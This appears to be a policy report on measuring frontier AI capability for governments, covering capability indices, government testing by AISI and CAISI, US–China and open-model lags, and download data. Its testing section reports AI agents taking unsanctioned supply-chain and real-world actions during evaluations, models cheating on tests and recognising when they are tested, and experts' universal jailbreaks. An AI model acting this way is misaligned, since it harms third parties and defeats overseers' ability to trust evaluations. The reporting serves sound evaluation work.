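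METR argues that its exponential trend fits models from 2019 to early 2025 much better than a linear or hyperbolic curve. This does not really contradict the reanalysis, because METR's "linear" curve adds the same number of hours to the horizon each year, whereas the straight line in the reanalysis multiplies the horizon by the same factor each year. One commenter who knew METR's data objected that the other shapes would fit the older models badly, but there was still little difference in fit after those models were added to the reanalysis. METR also argues against a levelling-off curve because it has seen no sign of a slowdown, but the early part of such a curve looks exponential too. A government can reasonably plan around the recent doubling time for a year or so, but METR's data alone cannot justify a forecast for 2030.

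### Does capability have a unit?

Epoch AI describes the ECI as a linear scale, on which a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Lewis thinks no measure of AI capability can support such comparisons. Temperature scales can, because physicists have a theory against which to check their thermometers. In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) argues that AI benchmarks can usually show which of two models is better, but not by how much.

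The size of each step in the ECI depends on the assumed formula. Under that formula, for example, going from 27% to 50% on a benchmark takes the same gain in capability as going from 50% to 73%. A different curve would give different steps, and the data provide little basis for choosing between them. Lewis points out that when Epoch's researchers replaced the formula's S-shaped curve with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, the fit was almost identical.

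METR's time horizon is measured in hours, which are a real unit, but capability need not be proportional to them. If it were, the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, from 4.9 to 12 hours, would be a bigger advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5. On a logarithmic scale, it is only about 1.3 doublings. The ECI's graph looks steady and METR's looks explosive because they plot much the same progress on different scales. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of 5 points roughly matched one doubling of the time horizon. At that ratio, 14 points a year corresponds to a doubling about every 4.3 months.

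Lewis's more serious objection is that the same flaw could have produced the 2024 acceleration in both the ECI and the time horizons, so the two measures may not independently confirm it. From 2024 onwards, researchers released many new benchmarks for mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which are skills that reasoning models are good at. Lewis calculates that these newer benchmarks have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as the older ones. A constant rate of improvement might therefore look like an acceleration as testing moved from the older benchmarks to the newer ones.

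METR's suite similarly combines very short tasks with longer ones. A small improvement on single steps can produce a large improvement on long tasks. If a task takes 50 steps and fails when any step fails, a model that gets each step right 98% of the time will finish about 36% of such tasks, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish about 61%. Lewis finds that METR's scores started rising faster at about the time models moved from the short tasks to the long ones.

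One good reply is that the ECI estimates a slope for each benchmark so that steeper benchmarks do not count as faster progress. Lewis accepts that this works if every benchmark follows the same shape of curve, but doubts that they do. Epoch also looked for an acceleration in other data, and found one in a set of mathematics benchmarks and in time horizons, but not in WeirdML. Lewis replies that the artefact would produce this pattern, because the mathematics set also mixes older and newer tests, while WeirdML is a single benchmark with no join. But the same pattern would appear if reasoning models had improved faster at mathematics than at the tasks in WeirdML. Lewis calls the evidence "far from conclusive", and that seems right. The acceleration may well be real, but the two indices together are weaker evidence for it than they first appear.

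Many questions officials ask depend only on the order of the models' scores. For example, an analyst can use that order to find when an American model first reached a Chinese model's current score, and stretching or squeezing the scale would not change the date. Claims that progress has doubled in speed, or that one release was a bigger leap than another, depend on the size of a point and need much more caution.

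### Errors in the benchmarks

Mistakes in benchmarks distort an index built from them. Ho and colleagues note that some benchmarks have high error rates, which limits the score that even a perfect model can reach. If 10% of a benchmark's answers are wrong, a model that solves 95% of the valid questions will score about 85.5%. With a slope of 0.21, the formula would place the model 8.4 points above the benchmark's difficulty instead of the correct 14.0. That 5.6-point gap equals almost five months of progress at the recent rate. Results from other benchmarks would dilute the error. According to Lewis, Epoch also adjusts for benchmarks whose maximum is below 100%, but this only helps if somebody has found the mistakes.

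The choice of scores can bias the index too. Some come from developers, who may publish only their best results or train their models to do well on popular tests. Epoch tries to offset selective reporting by running its own evaluations and using independent ones, but concedes that optimising for benchmarks can make some models look more capable than they are. The method also uses each benchmark's average score rather than individual questions, so splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence.

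### How far the tests are from real work

METR's tasks come with complete instructions and a result that software can check, whereas most jobs involve other people, unclear goals and knowledge built up over months. The professionals whose times METR records have little background on each task, so METR compares them to new hires or freelancers. Lewis notes that METR's own engineers were about ten times faster than its contractors at maintenance tasks on METR's code. A task that counts as ten hours long may therefore take an experienced employee only one hour.

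METR has also found that AI agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when it only has to pass automated checks. This may help explain why longer horizons did not quickly make programmers much more productive. Lewis cites METR studies from 2025 and 2026 in which AI's effect on software engineers' speed ranged from about 20% slower to about 20% faster, while horizons rose from roughly one hour to five.

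The November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), looked at work that is harder to score. Models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These weaknesses matter for whether AI can automate AI research, which requires deciding what is worth studying as well as writing code that runs. Even so, a heavily redacted METR study from earlier in November suggested that AI might be doubling the speed of AI progress at Anthropic.

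Lewis would prefer policymakers to look at concrete consequences where they can, such as unemployment and productivity for the economy, or incidents and insurance premiums for cybersecurity. These are closer to what governments care about, but they change only after people have started using a model. An official who waited for them would lose most of the early warning that capability measures can provide.

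## What governments learn by testing models themselves

Most public scores are for models that companies have already released. A government tester can sometimes test a model weeks before its release, while the developer can still fix a weakness or delay the launch. Developers may also give the tester access to a version with weaker safeguards.

Governments also have specialists whom outside researchers cannot easily consult. To judge whether a model's advice would help someone make a weapon, a tester needs to know which steps are hard, and much of that knowledge is classified. CAISI can draw on the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national-security experts from several agencies. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some on leading models that were still unreleased. Developers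 do not have to publish the results, and CAISI has published only a few, so officials know things about these models that few others outside the companies know.

### Access by agreement

As of late 2026, neither AISI nor CAISI could legally compel a developer to hand over a model. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI relies on the companies' goodwill. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the lack of a statutory power second among ten gaps in British policy.

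In September 2026, it became clear that AISI's access also depended on the American government. On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The White House had asked both companies to keep the models from AISI until American authorities had tested them, according to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, citing Politico. By 11 October the White House had reversed its decision to block British testing, according to Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, citing The Telegraph. AISI normally tests such models before release, so even a delay of a few weeks removes much of its advantage over outside testers.

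CAISI's access also depends on agreements. Its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI date from 2024 and continue in updated form, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed new ones in May 2026.

The White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, set up a separate review for models with advanced cyber abilities. Officials develop a classified benchmark, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other trusted partners. The order creates no mandatory licence or permit. Its threshold concerns only cyber ability, so it would not cover a model that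 was dangerous only in biology.

Officials briefed a few companies on the details of the White House's AI review on 4 August. The review applies to closed American models with state-of-the-art cyber abilities, according to *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua based on American media. American open-weight models are exempt, though officials might review them later if their abilities increase sharply.

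This exemption is defensible while open-weight models trail closed ones, because the government will usually have seen similar abilities already. But the government loses the chance to test a model while the result could still affect its release. A company can patch or withdraw a closed model, whereas nobody can recall weights that people have downloaded.

Companies may also find it hard to refuse a "voluntary" review. In June 2026 the administration asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 initially to a few government-approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). A directive had already forced Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Mythos 5 returned on a limited basis after the commerce secretary wrote that Anthropic's work with the government had produced significant progress, according to Axios' *AI access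 fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). After these events, a company might reasonably doubt that it could skip a review without consequences.

### What AISI has found

The AI Security Institute (AISI) published the fullest public account of its testing, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, in December 2025. The report draws on tests of more than 30 models since November 2023.

AISI's simplest tests are sets of questions and small hacking challenges that software can mark. The biology and chemistry sets have more than 280 open-ended questions each, and people with PhDs or similar experience provided a baseline. In longer tasks, a model has to write a full laboratory protocol, which other AI models grade from 1 to 10. A score below 5 means the protocol lacks something essential. AISI tried some of the protocols in a laboratory to check that the grades were valid. It also gives models tools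 and puts them in simulated computer networks, runs experiments with human participants, and has experts attack the models' safeguards. Unless AISI states otherwise, each model attempts each task ten times.

| What AISI measured | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Success at apprentice-level cyber tasks | under 9% (late 2023) | 50% (2025) |
| Success at software tasks that take an expert at least an hour | under 5% (late 2023) | over 40% (mid-2025) |
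| Score on biology questions, where experts got 38% | about 23% (2022) | about 61% (2025) |
| Success at 11 simplified self-replication tasks | under 5% (early 2023) | over 60% (summer 2025) |
| Expert time needed to defeat biological-misuse safeguards | 10 minutes | over 7 hours, for a model released six months later |

AISI reports its biology results relative to the experts' scores, which makes them easy to misread. Models beat the experts by up to 60%, but the experts scored 38%, so the best model got about 61% (38 × 1.6). On questions about failed experiments, the experts scored 44% and the best models scored almost 90% higher, or about 83%.

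A model that scores well on questions may still not help a beginner, so AISI tested this more directly. It had non-experts write protocols for recovering a virus, some with leading models and others with only the internet. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high with a model (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). The ratio of success rates is smaller than the ratio of odds. If 10% of the internet group had written a feasible protocol, for example, about 34% of the model group would have done so.

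In 2025, a model completed at least one of AISI's expert-level cyber security tasks for the first time. These tasks typically require more than ten years of experience. The length of cyber tasks that models could complete with a 50% success rate was doubling roughly every eight months. Models did much worse in a cyber range, a simulated network in which an attacker must complete a long series of steps. AISI published results for the first three of nine stages in one range, and models rarely completed the second and third.

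AISI's experts defeated the safeguards of every system they tested. They found "universal jailbreaks", ways of phrasing or disguising requests that make a model answer many kinds of forbidden question. The increase from 10 minutes to over 7 hours is real progress, but it compares only two models, in one of the most heavily defended areas. Basic, widely available attacks still worked on other recent models. More capable models were not reliably safer. In data from a public attack competition, capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks.

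The AI Security Institute (AISI) planned to publish regular editions, but its *Updates on AISI's work* listed no second edition by late October 2026. AISI has instead published separate studies, several of which name the models. Their findings soon made the cyber-range result out of date. In spring 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did significantly better at multi-step attacks, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of the simulations. AISI also found that the length of the cyber tasks that models could complete was now doubling every few months.

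In September 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. These attacks reach a target through software or services it relies on. AI agents also took sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations during a routine cyber evaluation. AISI disclosed the incident, investigated why Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack, and changed the security of its test environment. Governments that test dangerous abilities therefore have to guard against causing harm through their own tests.

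### How far to trust the results

The Trends Report does not name models or companies. AISI's stated aim was to show general trends rather than compare developers, which can mostly be done without names. But a ministry choosing which model to buy needs the names, because safeguards differ so much between companies. Outsiders also need them to compare AISI's results with other tests of the same models.

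Many of the charts show the best score so far, so the line can never fall. It also tends to run slightly high, because the top score in a group of models is often partly due to luck. For some models released before 2025, AISI tested a later version but plotted its score at the original release date. This can make the early scores too high, so later progress looks slower than it was.

Some of the task sets are small. The self-replication trend uses 11 of the 20 tasks in AISI's benchmark. A model that always succeeds at seven of them and always fails the other four scores 64%, with a standard error of about 15 percentage points by AISI's formula. Repeating each task a hundred times would not reduce this error, because it comes from having so few tasks. The error is too small to explain the rise from under 5% to over 60%, but a ten-point difference between two models amounts to about one task.

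The difficulty levels are rough too. In one place AISI equates apprentice level with less than a year of experience, and in another with one to three years. It also relied on experts' estimates of how long the cyber tasks would take, whereas METR times people on most of its tasks.

A larger source of error is elicitation, the work of drawing out a model's abilities. A model's score depends partly on its scaffold, the software that gives it tools and instructions. After two weeks of concentrated work on a better scaffold, AISI raised one model's success rate on a set of cyber tasks by nearly 10 percentage points. The best scaffold reached 25% success with about 13% as many tokens as an unoptimised one. AISI does not always put in this much work, often cannot fine-tune the models and does not give them as much compute as they could use. Its scores may therefore be too low, especially as estimates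 of what a determined attacker could achieve. Two weeks is nearly half of the longest access period under the American order, so a tester working under that order would have to choose between improving the scaffold and testing more abilities.

The limit on compute can distort trends as well as single scores. In 2026 AISI found that raising the limit changed how fast the leading models appeared to improve. If newer models make better use of extra compute, a fixed limit will hide part of their progress. But if the limit rises every year, it is harder to tell how much of the improvement in scores comes from better models and how much from the higher limit.

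Tests can also overstate a model's abilities, because a model that cheats by finding a shortcut may get credit for a skill it does not have. AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Models may also recognise that they are being tested and behave differently. A success that testers have checked for cheating is therefore fairly good evidence that a model can do something, while a failure is weaker evidence that it cannot.

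Government testers do best on coverage, since they can include models that the public has not seen. But their coverage depends on what the companies agree to share. AISI also concentrates on the most advanced models, so governments learn little from its results about the many smaller models that people also use.

### The international network

Other countries have followed AISI's example. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count ten that have similar organisations, often with British help, including France and Japan. The American government announced a network of such institutes at the AI Seoul Summit and hosted its first meeting in San Francisco. The network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

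The network has mainly produced shared methods so far. In a joint exercise that AISI described in July 2025, members worked on how to test AI agents for fraud, cyber threats and leaks of sensitive information. NIST reports that the network has since published a list of key practices and open questions, and by July 2026 its members had met in Seoul to continue that work. Shared methods are useful because two institutes can get different scores for the same model if they allow different amounts of compute.

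Most joint results on particular models have come from Britain and the United States. In late 2024, AISI and CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. AISI and CAISI assessed Kimi K3 together in 2026. Joint tests let a second government check the work without anyone publishing the test questions. But the two bodies are close partners, so their agreement would not persuade everyone, least of all the Chinese developers they assess.

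### Should the results be public?

Confidential testing has advantages. A company is more likely to hand over an unreleased model if its weaknesses will not be made public immediately, and testers can be blunt when only officials and the developer will read their findings. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) describes how AISI shares its findings with companies, which use them to strengthen their safeguards. Publishing a jailbreak before the company had fixed it would mostly help attackers. AISI also withholds the details of its most dangerous tasks, which seems plainly right for tests involving viruses.

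Outsiders cannot find mistakes in results they never see. METR published GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon under two ways of counting cheating, so readers could argue about which to use. In a classified evaluation, officials might receive only one figure and never learn how much it depended on the scoring rule.

In 2026, White House officials directed CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises Wall Street Journal reporting. CAISI was expected to continue testing inside government. The halt was not complete, since the joint assessment of Kimi K3 appeared in July. Senator Budd's office (2026) released a letter urging the White House to let CAISI publish, partly because its research helps companies build better models and benchmarks. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based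 Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues more generally that people should not have to accept high-stakes AI outputs on "institutional faith" without verifiable evidence.

The administration also kept the rules of its new review private. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported concerns in the industry that companies that had not been briefed might stay out because they knew too little about it. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished more than a month after officials finalised it. The case for secrecy is weak because a rule about which models qualify for testing does not explain how to carry out an attack, though the exact cyber threshold might reveal something about the classified benchmark.

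Governments could resolve much of the conflict over publishing test results by releasing the findings and keeping the tasks secret. Once the developer had fixed any urgent weakness, an agency could publish the model's name, the number of tasks, the compute limit, how cheating was treated and the margin of error. It could also let a partner institute rerun a sample of the tasks. Some developers might then share less, which they would be free to do as long as access is voluntary.

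## How many months behind: comparing countries and open models

A capability lag is the time since the leading models reached the score that a trailing model has now:

lag = date of comparison − date when the leaders first reached that score

People use months behind to compare China with the United States and open-weight models with closed ones. The two gaps are usually similar because most of the best Chinese models are open-weight, but they are not identical. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that on 3 December 2026 the best Chinese open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.

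### From points to months

If the frontier rises steadily, dividing a model's gap in index points by the frontier's yearly gain gives its lag in years. At the recent pace of 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, the ECI, a model 7 points behind is 7/14 of a year behind, or six months. If the gap is uncertain by 3 points either way, the lag is uncertain by 3/14 of a year, or about two and a half months, so the true lag could be between about three and a half and eight and a half months.

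Published lags often differ from this simple division. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models had trailed by an average of 8 points since January. The division gives a lag of almost seven months, but Epoch reported four, mainly because it counted an open model as having caught up with an older closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of the refits to resampled scores. If Epoch had required the open model's best estimate to be higher, the lag would have been six months. Four months is therefore closer to the shortest lag consistent with the data than to a best guess.

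Another difficulty is that companies release models every few weeks or months, so the frontier rises in steps and a trailing model's score rarely matches an earlier leader's exactly. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 describes three solutions: matching the trailing model to the next leader above it, matching it to the next one below, or comparing smooth trend lines. In Epoch's May data, for example, Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, scored slightly more (153.5), and GPT-5, from August 2025, slightly less (150.0). Kimi K2.6 was therefore five months behind if matched to Gemini 3 Pro and more than eight if matched to GPT-5. A straight line between the two gives almost seven. scaling01 prefers trend lines, which seems right for comparing countries, though they are less informative about any particular model.

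The lag also depends on the date of comparison. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and 93 days behind on 3 December, because a lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. If that took 90 days from release, the lag would climb from 64 days to 154 and average 109. Raschka's figures are for the day of release, so they leave out this growth. Epoch's four months includes it because it is an average over every day in the period.

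All these estimates compare public models. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private ones. If an American company had used a model internally for three months before releasing it, a model that matched it would be three months further behind than the release dates suggest. But Chinese companies may also have unreleased models, so outsiders cannot tell how much the gap between the countries' best systems differs from the public one.

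### CAISI's eight months

The most prominent official estimate is the eight-month lag that CAISI reported for DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026. CAISI ran the model on nine benchmarks in five domains, and used results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks to compare it with older models. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5.

GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the comparison, scored 1260 to V4 Pro's 800. Every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, so the 460-point difference multiplies them by about 12.5 (3 to the power of 2.3). On a task that GPT-5.5 had an even chance of solving, V4 Pro would succeed about 7% of the time.

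V4 Pro's margin of error was 28 points. If GPT-5 also scored about 800, the American frontier rose 460 points in the eight and a half months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, or about 54 points a month. The margin is then worth only about two weeks. Statistical noise therefore cannot explain DeepSeek's figure of two months, but the choice of benchmarks can:

| Benchmark | Domain | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
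|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cyber | 32% | 71% |
| PortBench | Software engineering | 44% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Abstract reasoning | 46% | 79% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software engineering | 74% | 81% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Natural sciences | 90% | 96% |
| FrontierScience | Natural sciences | 74% | 79% |
| Three mathematics contests | Mathematics | 96 to 97% | 96 to 100% |

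V4 Pro was far behind on only three of the nine benchmarks, and none of those three appeared in DeepSeek's report. The mathematics tests could not have shown much of a gap, because both models scored close to the maximum.

The eight-month estimate depends heavily on those three tests. CAISI developed two of them, and outsiders cannot inspect the questions in PortBench or the semi-private part of ARC-AGI-2. CAISI also estimated V4 Pro's cyber score from a subset of the tasks. It gives every domain equal weight, so a single cyber benchmark can count for as much as three mathematics benchmarks together, and different weights would give a different number of months.

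CAISI answers the charge of cherry-picking by saying that it fixed its test suite in advance. It therefore cannot have picked tests because V4 Pro did badly on them, though the suite can still favour what American models are good at. Some outside evidence also supports the longer lag. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found open models 8 to 10 months behind on private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. Epoch AI thinks a plausible reason is that open-weight developers do more to optimise their models for public tests. If so, CAISI's figure is the better guide to how V4 Pro would handle unfamiliar problems, and DeepSeek's to how it would handle work that resembles the public tests.

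### Other Chinese models

CAISI's 2025 evaluations already showed that the gap varied by task, though they did not express it in months. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, from November 2025, beat GPT-5 by 93% to 92% on one mathematics test but solved 40% of the tasks in Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, compared with 74% for GPT-5.

After the V4 Pro evaluation, The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reported CAISI's claim that Chinese models were falling further behind. In July 2026, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 lagged by six months overall and four in cyber, which did not continue that trend. However, some of the apparent improvement may be due to the evaluation leaving out abstract reasoning, one of V4 Pro's weakest areas. Z.ai had described GLM-5.2's coding ability as between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 42%, well below the 60% that CAISI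 had recorded for the older Opus 4.6.

Kimi K3 followed later that month. UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested it on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. In a separate test with 41 vulnerabilities in the software behind the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never gained the ability to run arbitrary code on the target, while the best models did so for about 20 of the vulnerabilities.

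The two institutes did not convert these results into months. They based Kimi K3's overall cyber score on the browser test alone, because the model's hosting arrangements limited what they could run, and the score had a wider margin of error than those of other models. Raschka puts Kimi K3 95 days behind when its weights came out. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, guessed at least four months and probably six, partly because the model seemed likely to do better on benchmarks than in practical use.

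### Why the estimates disagree

Comparing estimates for the same model removes most of the effect of the date. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb calculated lags for V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 on a general index published by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The British institute AISI tested the same two models for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, using 70 short tasks and a smaller number of long simulated attacks.

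| Estimate | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| yaroslavvb, Artificial Analysis index | 2.2 months | 3.4 months |
| AISI, short cyber tasks | 5 months | 4 months |
| AISI, long simulated attacks | more than 7 months | just under 7 months |
| CAISI, cyber | not given | about 4 months |
| CAISI, overall | about 8 months | about 6 months |

V4 Pro's estimated lag ranges from about two months to eight, depending only on the choice of tests. Which of the two models was closer to the frontier at release also depends on the tests. Within cyber security, GLM-5.2's estimated lag varies by about three months with the length of the task. AISI considers the long attacks weaker evidence because it has fewer of them and because a model may get stuck through poor planning rather than poor hacking.

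The two best-known estimates from the autumn are harder to compare. In October 2026, Barry reported for Epoch AI in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on a cyber version of the ECI, was six to seven months behind. Raschka's December estimate of three months is for a different model on a general index, and Moonshot had not published that model's weights when Barry's estimate appeared. The newer model must account for some of the difference between the estimates, but the table shows that the choice of tests alone can produce a difference at least as large.

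How far open models lag clearly depends on the domain, but it is not settled which domains have the longer lags. Epoch's figures suggest a longer lag in cyber security than overall, with four months overall in May and six to seven months in cyber security in October. CAISI's figures for GLM-5.2 show the opposite, with six months overall and four in cyber security. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also lists a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly.

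The lag also shows no clear trend over time. Epoch AI's estimate of the average lag rose from three months in October 2025 to four months in early 2026, while AISI's estimate of the cyber lag fell from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months in mid-2026. In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, Dborin (2026) extrapolated the shrinking lag on the Artificial Analysis headline index to zero on the date in the title. Dborin doubted the forecast because the average lag across 18 benchmarks had stayed flat at just under five months. The best open model was still 93 days behind on that date according to Raschka's calculation, which uses a different Artificial Analysis index designed for comparisons over time.

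### Can a number of months guide policy?

A month of lag represents a larger difference in ability when models improve faster. thezvi makes this point about Kimi K3, writing that "the months are denser now". Before reasoning models, the ECI rose 6 points a year, so a four-month lag was worth 2 points. At 14 points a year, the same lag is worth almost 5. A country could stay four months behind while the difference between its models and the leaders' more than doubled.

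The lag in months can also shrink while the gap in ability stays the same. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that the longest tasks closed models could handle were 1.74 times as long as those open models could handle. With closed models' task length doubling every 5.5 months, that was a lag of 4.4 months. At the doubling time of 3.6 months reported in November, the same ratio would be a lag of only 2.9 months. An official who saw the lag fall might think open models had improved relative to closed ones, when closed models had just started improving faster. Publishing the gap in ability next to the lag in months would prevent this mistake.

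For cyber defence, a lag in months is useful because it suggests how long defenders have to prepare, and AISI uses it this way. Closed models made a large jump in cyber ability in April 2026, so a lag of four to seven months implied that open models would match them between August and November. Barry's October estimate is roughly consistent with that, putting the best open model level with the closed frontier of March or April. Defenders should plan on the short end of the range, since being ready too early does much less harm than being ready too late. They should also watch for particular abilities, because a model can be dangerous while still well behind the frontier. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, at roughly $1,000 each.

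A model's lag is a weaker guide to what it can do in practice when the model is cheap to run, because an attacker can afford more attempts. At list prices, one of AISI's long simulated attacks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. For the price of one attempt with Opus, an attacker could make about 70 with V4 Pro. Extra attempts help if a model sometimes succeeds, but not if it always gets stuck at the same step. Kimi K3 completed the whole company-network attack in one of its ten attempts, while the best model did so in seven of ten. If Kimi K3's true success rate is 10% and its attempts are independent, it has about a 72% chance of succeeding at least once in twelve attempts.

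Ordinary customers make a similar trade-off. In September 2025, CAISI found that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best for similar performance. By the V4 Pro evaluation, the Chinese model was cheaper than OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, with differences ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. A company that needs only what the leading models could do eight months ago has little reason to pay for the newest one. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) lists cost and near-frontier performance among the reasons American firms adopt Chinese models. Williams (2026), in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, warns that an American strategy built on the most advanced models could lose ground to cheaper open ones.

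A single number of months is therefore enough for a rough statement such as "Chinese models are months behind, not years", which every estimate here supports. It is too coarse for a decision that depends on whether the lag is three months or eight. For that, officials need a separate estimate of the lag in the relevant domain, measured partly on private tests. The estimate should state the matching rule and comparison date, and include the cost per completed task.

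## Use and spread of models: downloads, traffic and surveys

Governments want to know who uses which models, because a model's effect on an economy or on national security depends on how much it is used as well as how capable it is. CAISI's duties include assessing the adoption of foreign AI. But people use "adoption" to mean at least four things: downloads of a model's weights, derivative models built from it, the tokens it processes, and the people or firms that use it.

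A model's download count can differ enormously from its actual use. If a hospital group downloads an open-weight model once and runs it on its own servers for 5,000 doctors, outsiders see one download, no derivatives and no traffic. A programmer's automated test might download a small model 50 times a day without anyone ever asking it a question. Counting only these downloads, the small model would rank higher within a day.

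Stanford HAI, a research institute, points out that no central source has complete information on open models. A November 2026 House of Representatives report also found that the use of Chinese models was hard to track.

### What counts as a download

Most developers of open-weight models publish them on Hugging Face, a website that stores each model as a folder of files. To avoid counting every file separately, the site counts each request for certain "query files", usually a small settings file, as a download, according to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*. Some of these requests fetch only details about the file, so the count can rise without anyone receiving the weights.

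Automated software inflates download counts. For example, vLLM, a program for running models, fetches an old model called OPT-125M during routine testing, although hardly anyone uses that model for anything else. For datasets, Hugging Face counts everything one user fetches within five minutes as a single download, according to its *Datasets Download Stats*, but its public count for models has no such rule.

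Other practices make the count too low. A cloud company may download a model once, keep a copy and serve it to thousands of customers. People can also get models from other sites, such as ModelScope. If a program fetches the weights without requesting a query file, the site doesn't count the download, according to a reply in the forum thread *Why is the monthly download count for my uploaded models still showing*.

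Quantised copies can make download counts too low or too high. Quantising a model means storing its weights less precisely so that it fits on a smaller computer. Volunteers often do this and upload the result under their own names, so those downloads are not counted towards the original developer's total. But many of these copies are in a format called GGUF, for which the site counts every file, so downloading a folder with ten versions of one model adds ten downloads.

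Hugging Face's all-time download totals can even fall. In June 2026, a user posted daily records in the forum thread *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models*, showing that DeepSeek V4 Pro's total had dropped from 6.7 million to 6.0 million in five days. Hugging Face staff said this was a known issue that they were working on. Monthly growth calculated from such totals would have been negative.

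### From American to Chinese models

Two large studies of the spread of open models found that Chinese models overtook American ones in 2025, but their estimates of the lead differ.

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) uses Hugging Face's internal records from June 2020 to August 2025, which cover 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models of every kind, including image and speech models. It counts at most one download per user, per model, per day. Its main results exclude downloads of models more than a year old, because much of that traffic comes from outdated software. Among models created in the last year of the data, Chinese models had 17.1% of downloads and American models 15.8%. Before late 2022, the American share had been over 60%.

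More than half of the recent downloads were attributed to neither country. Unaffiliated users accounted for 33.8%, and international or online groups for 23.8%. One such group, which repackages models for the LM Studio app, accounted for 16.4%, more than DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen models combined. Many of these uploads are adapted copies of company models, so the national shares depend on whether a copy is credited to its uploader or to the original developer. A later version of the paper, *Economies of Open Intelligence*, describes both methods and notes that downloads do not directly measure deployment or revenue.

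*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 language models released since ChatGPT. It is part of the ATOM Project, which Lambert started in response to the wave of strong Chinese open models in 2025. Chinese models took the lead in cumulative downloads in late July 2025, and by March 2026 they had 1.15 billion downloads, compared with 723 million for American models. Qwen alone had 942 million, about twice as many as Meta's Llama.

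Lambert and Brand removed unusual spikes from the data up to 10 July 2025 but not from the later data, and China took the lead within weeks of that change. The change may have shifted the date of the crossover, but it is unlikely to explain a gap that reached 428 million. The Chinese share of new derivative models, a separate measure, also rose, from 10% in November 2023 to 70% in February 2026.

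The size of the Chinese lead depends heavily on what one counts:

| Measure | China | United States | China ÷ US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues, repeat downloads removed, to August 2025 | 17.1% | 15.8% | 1.1 |
| Their public dashboard, raw counts, 2025 | 44.2% | 27.9% | 1.6 |
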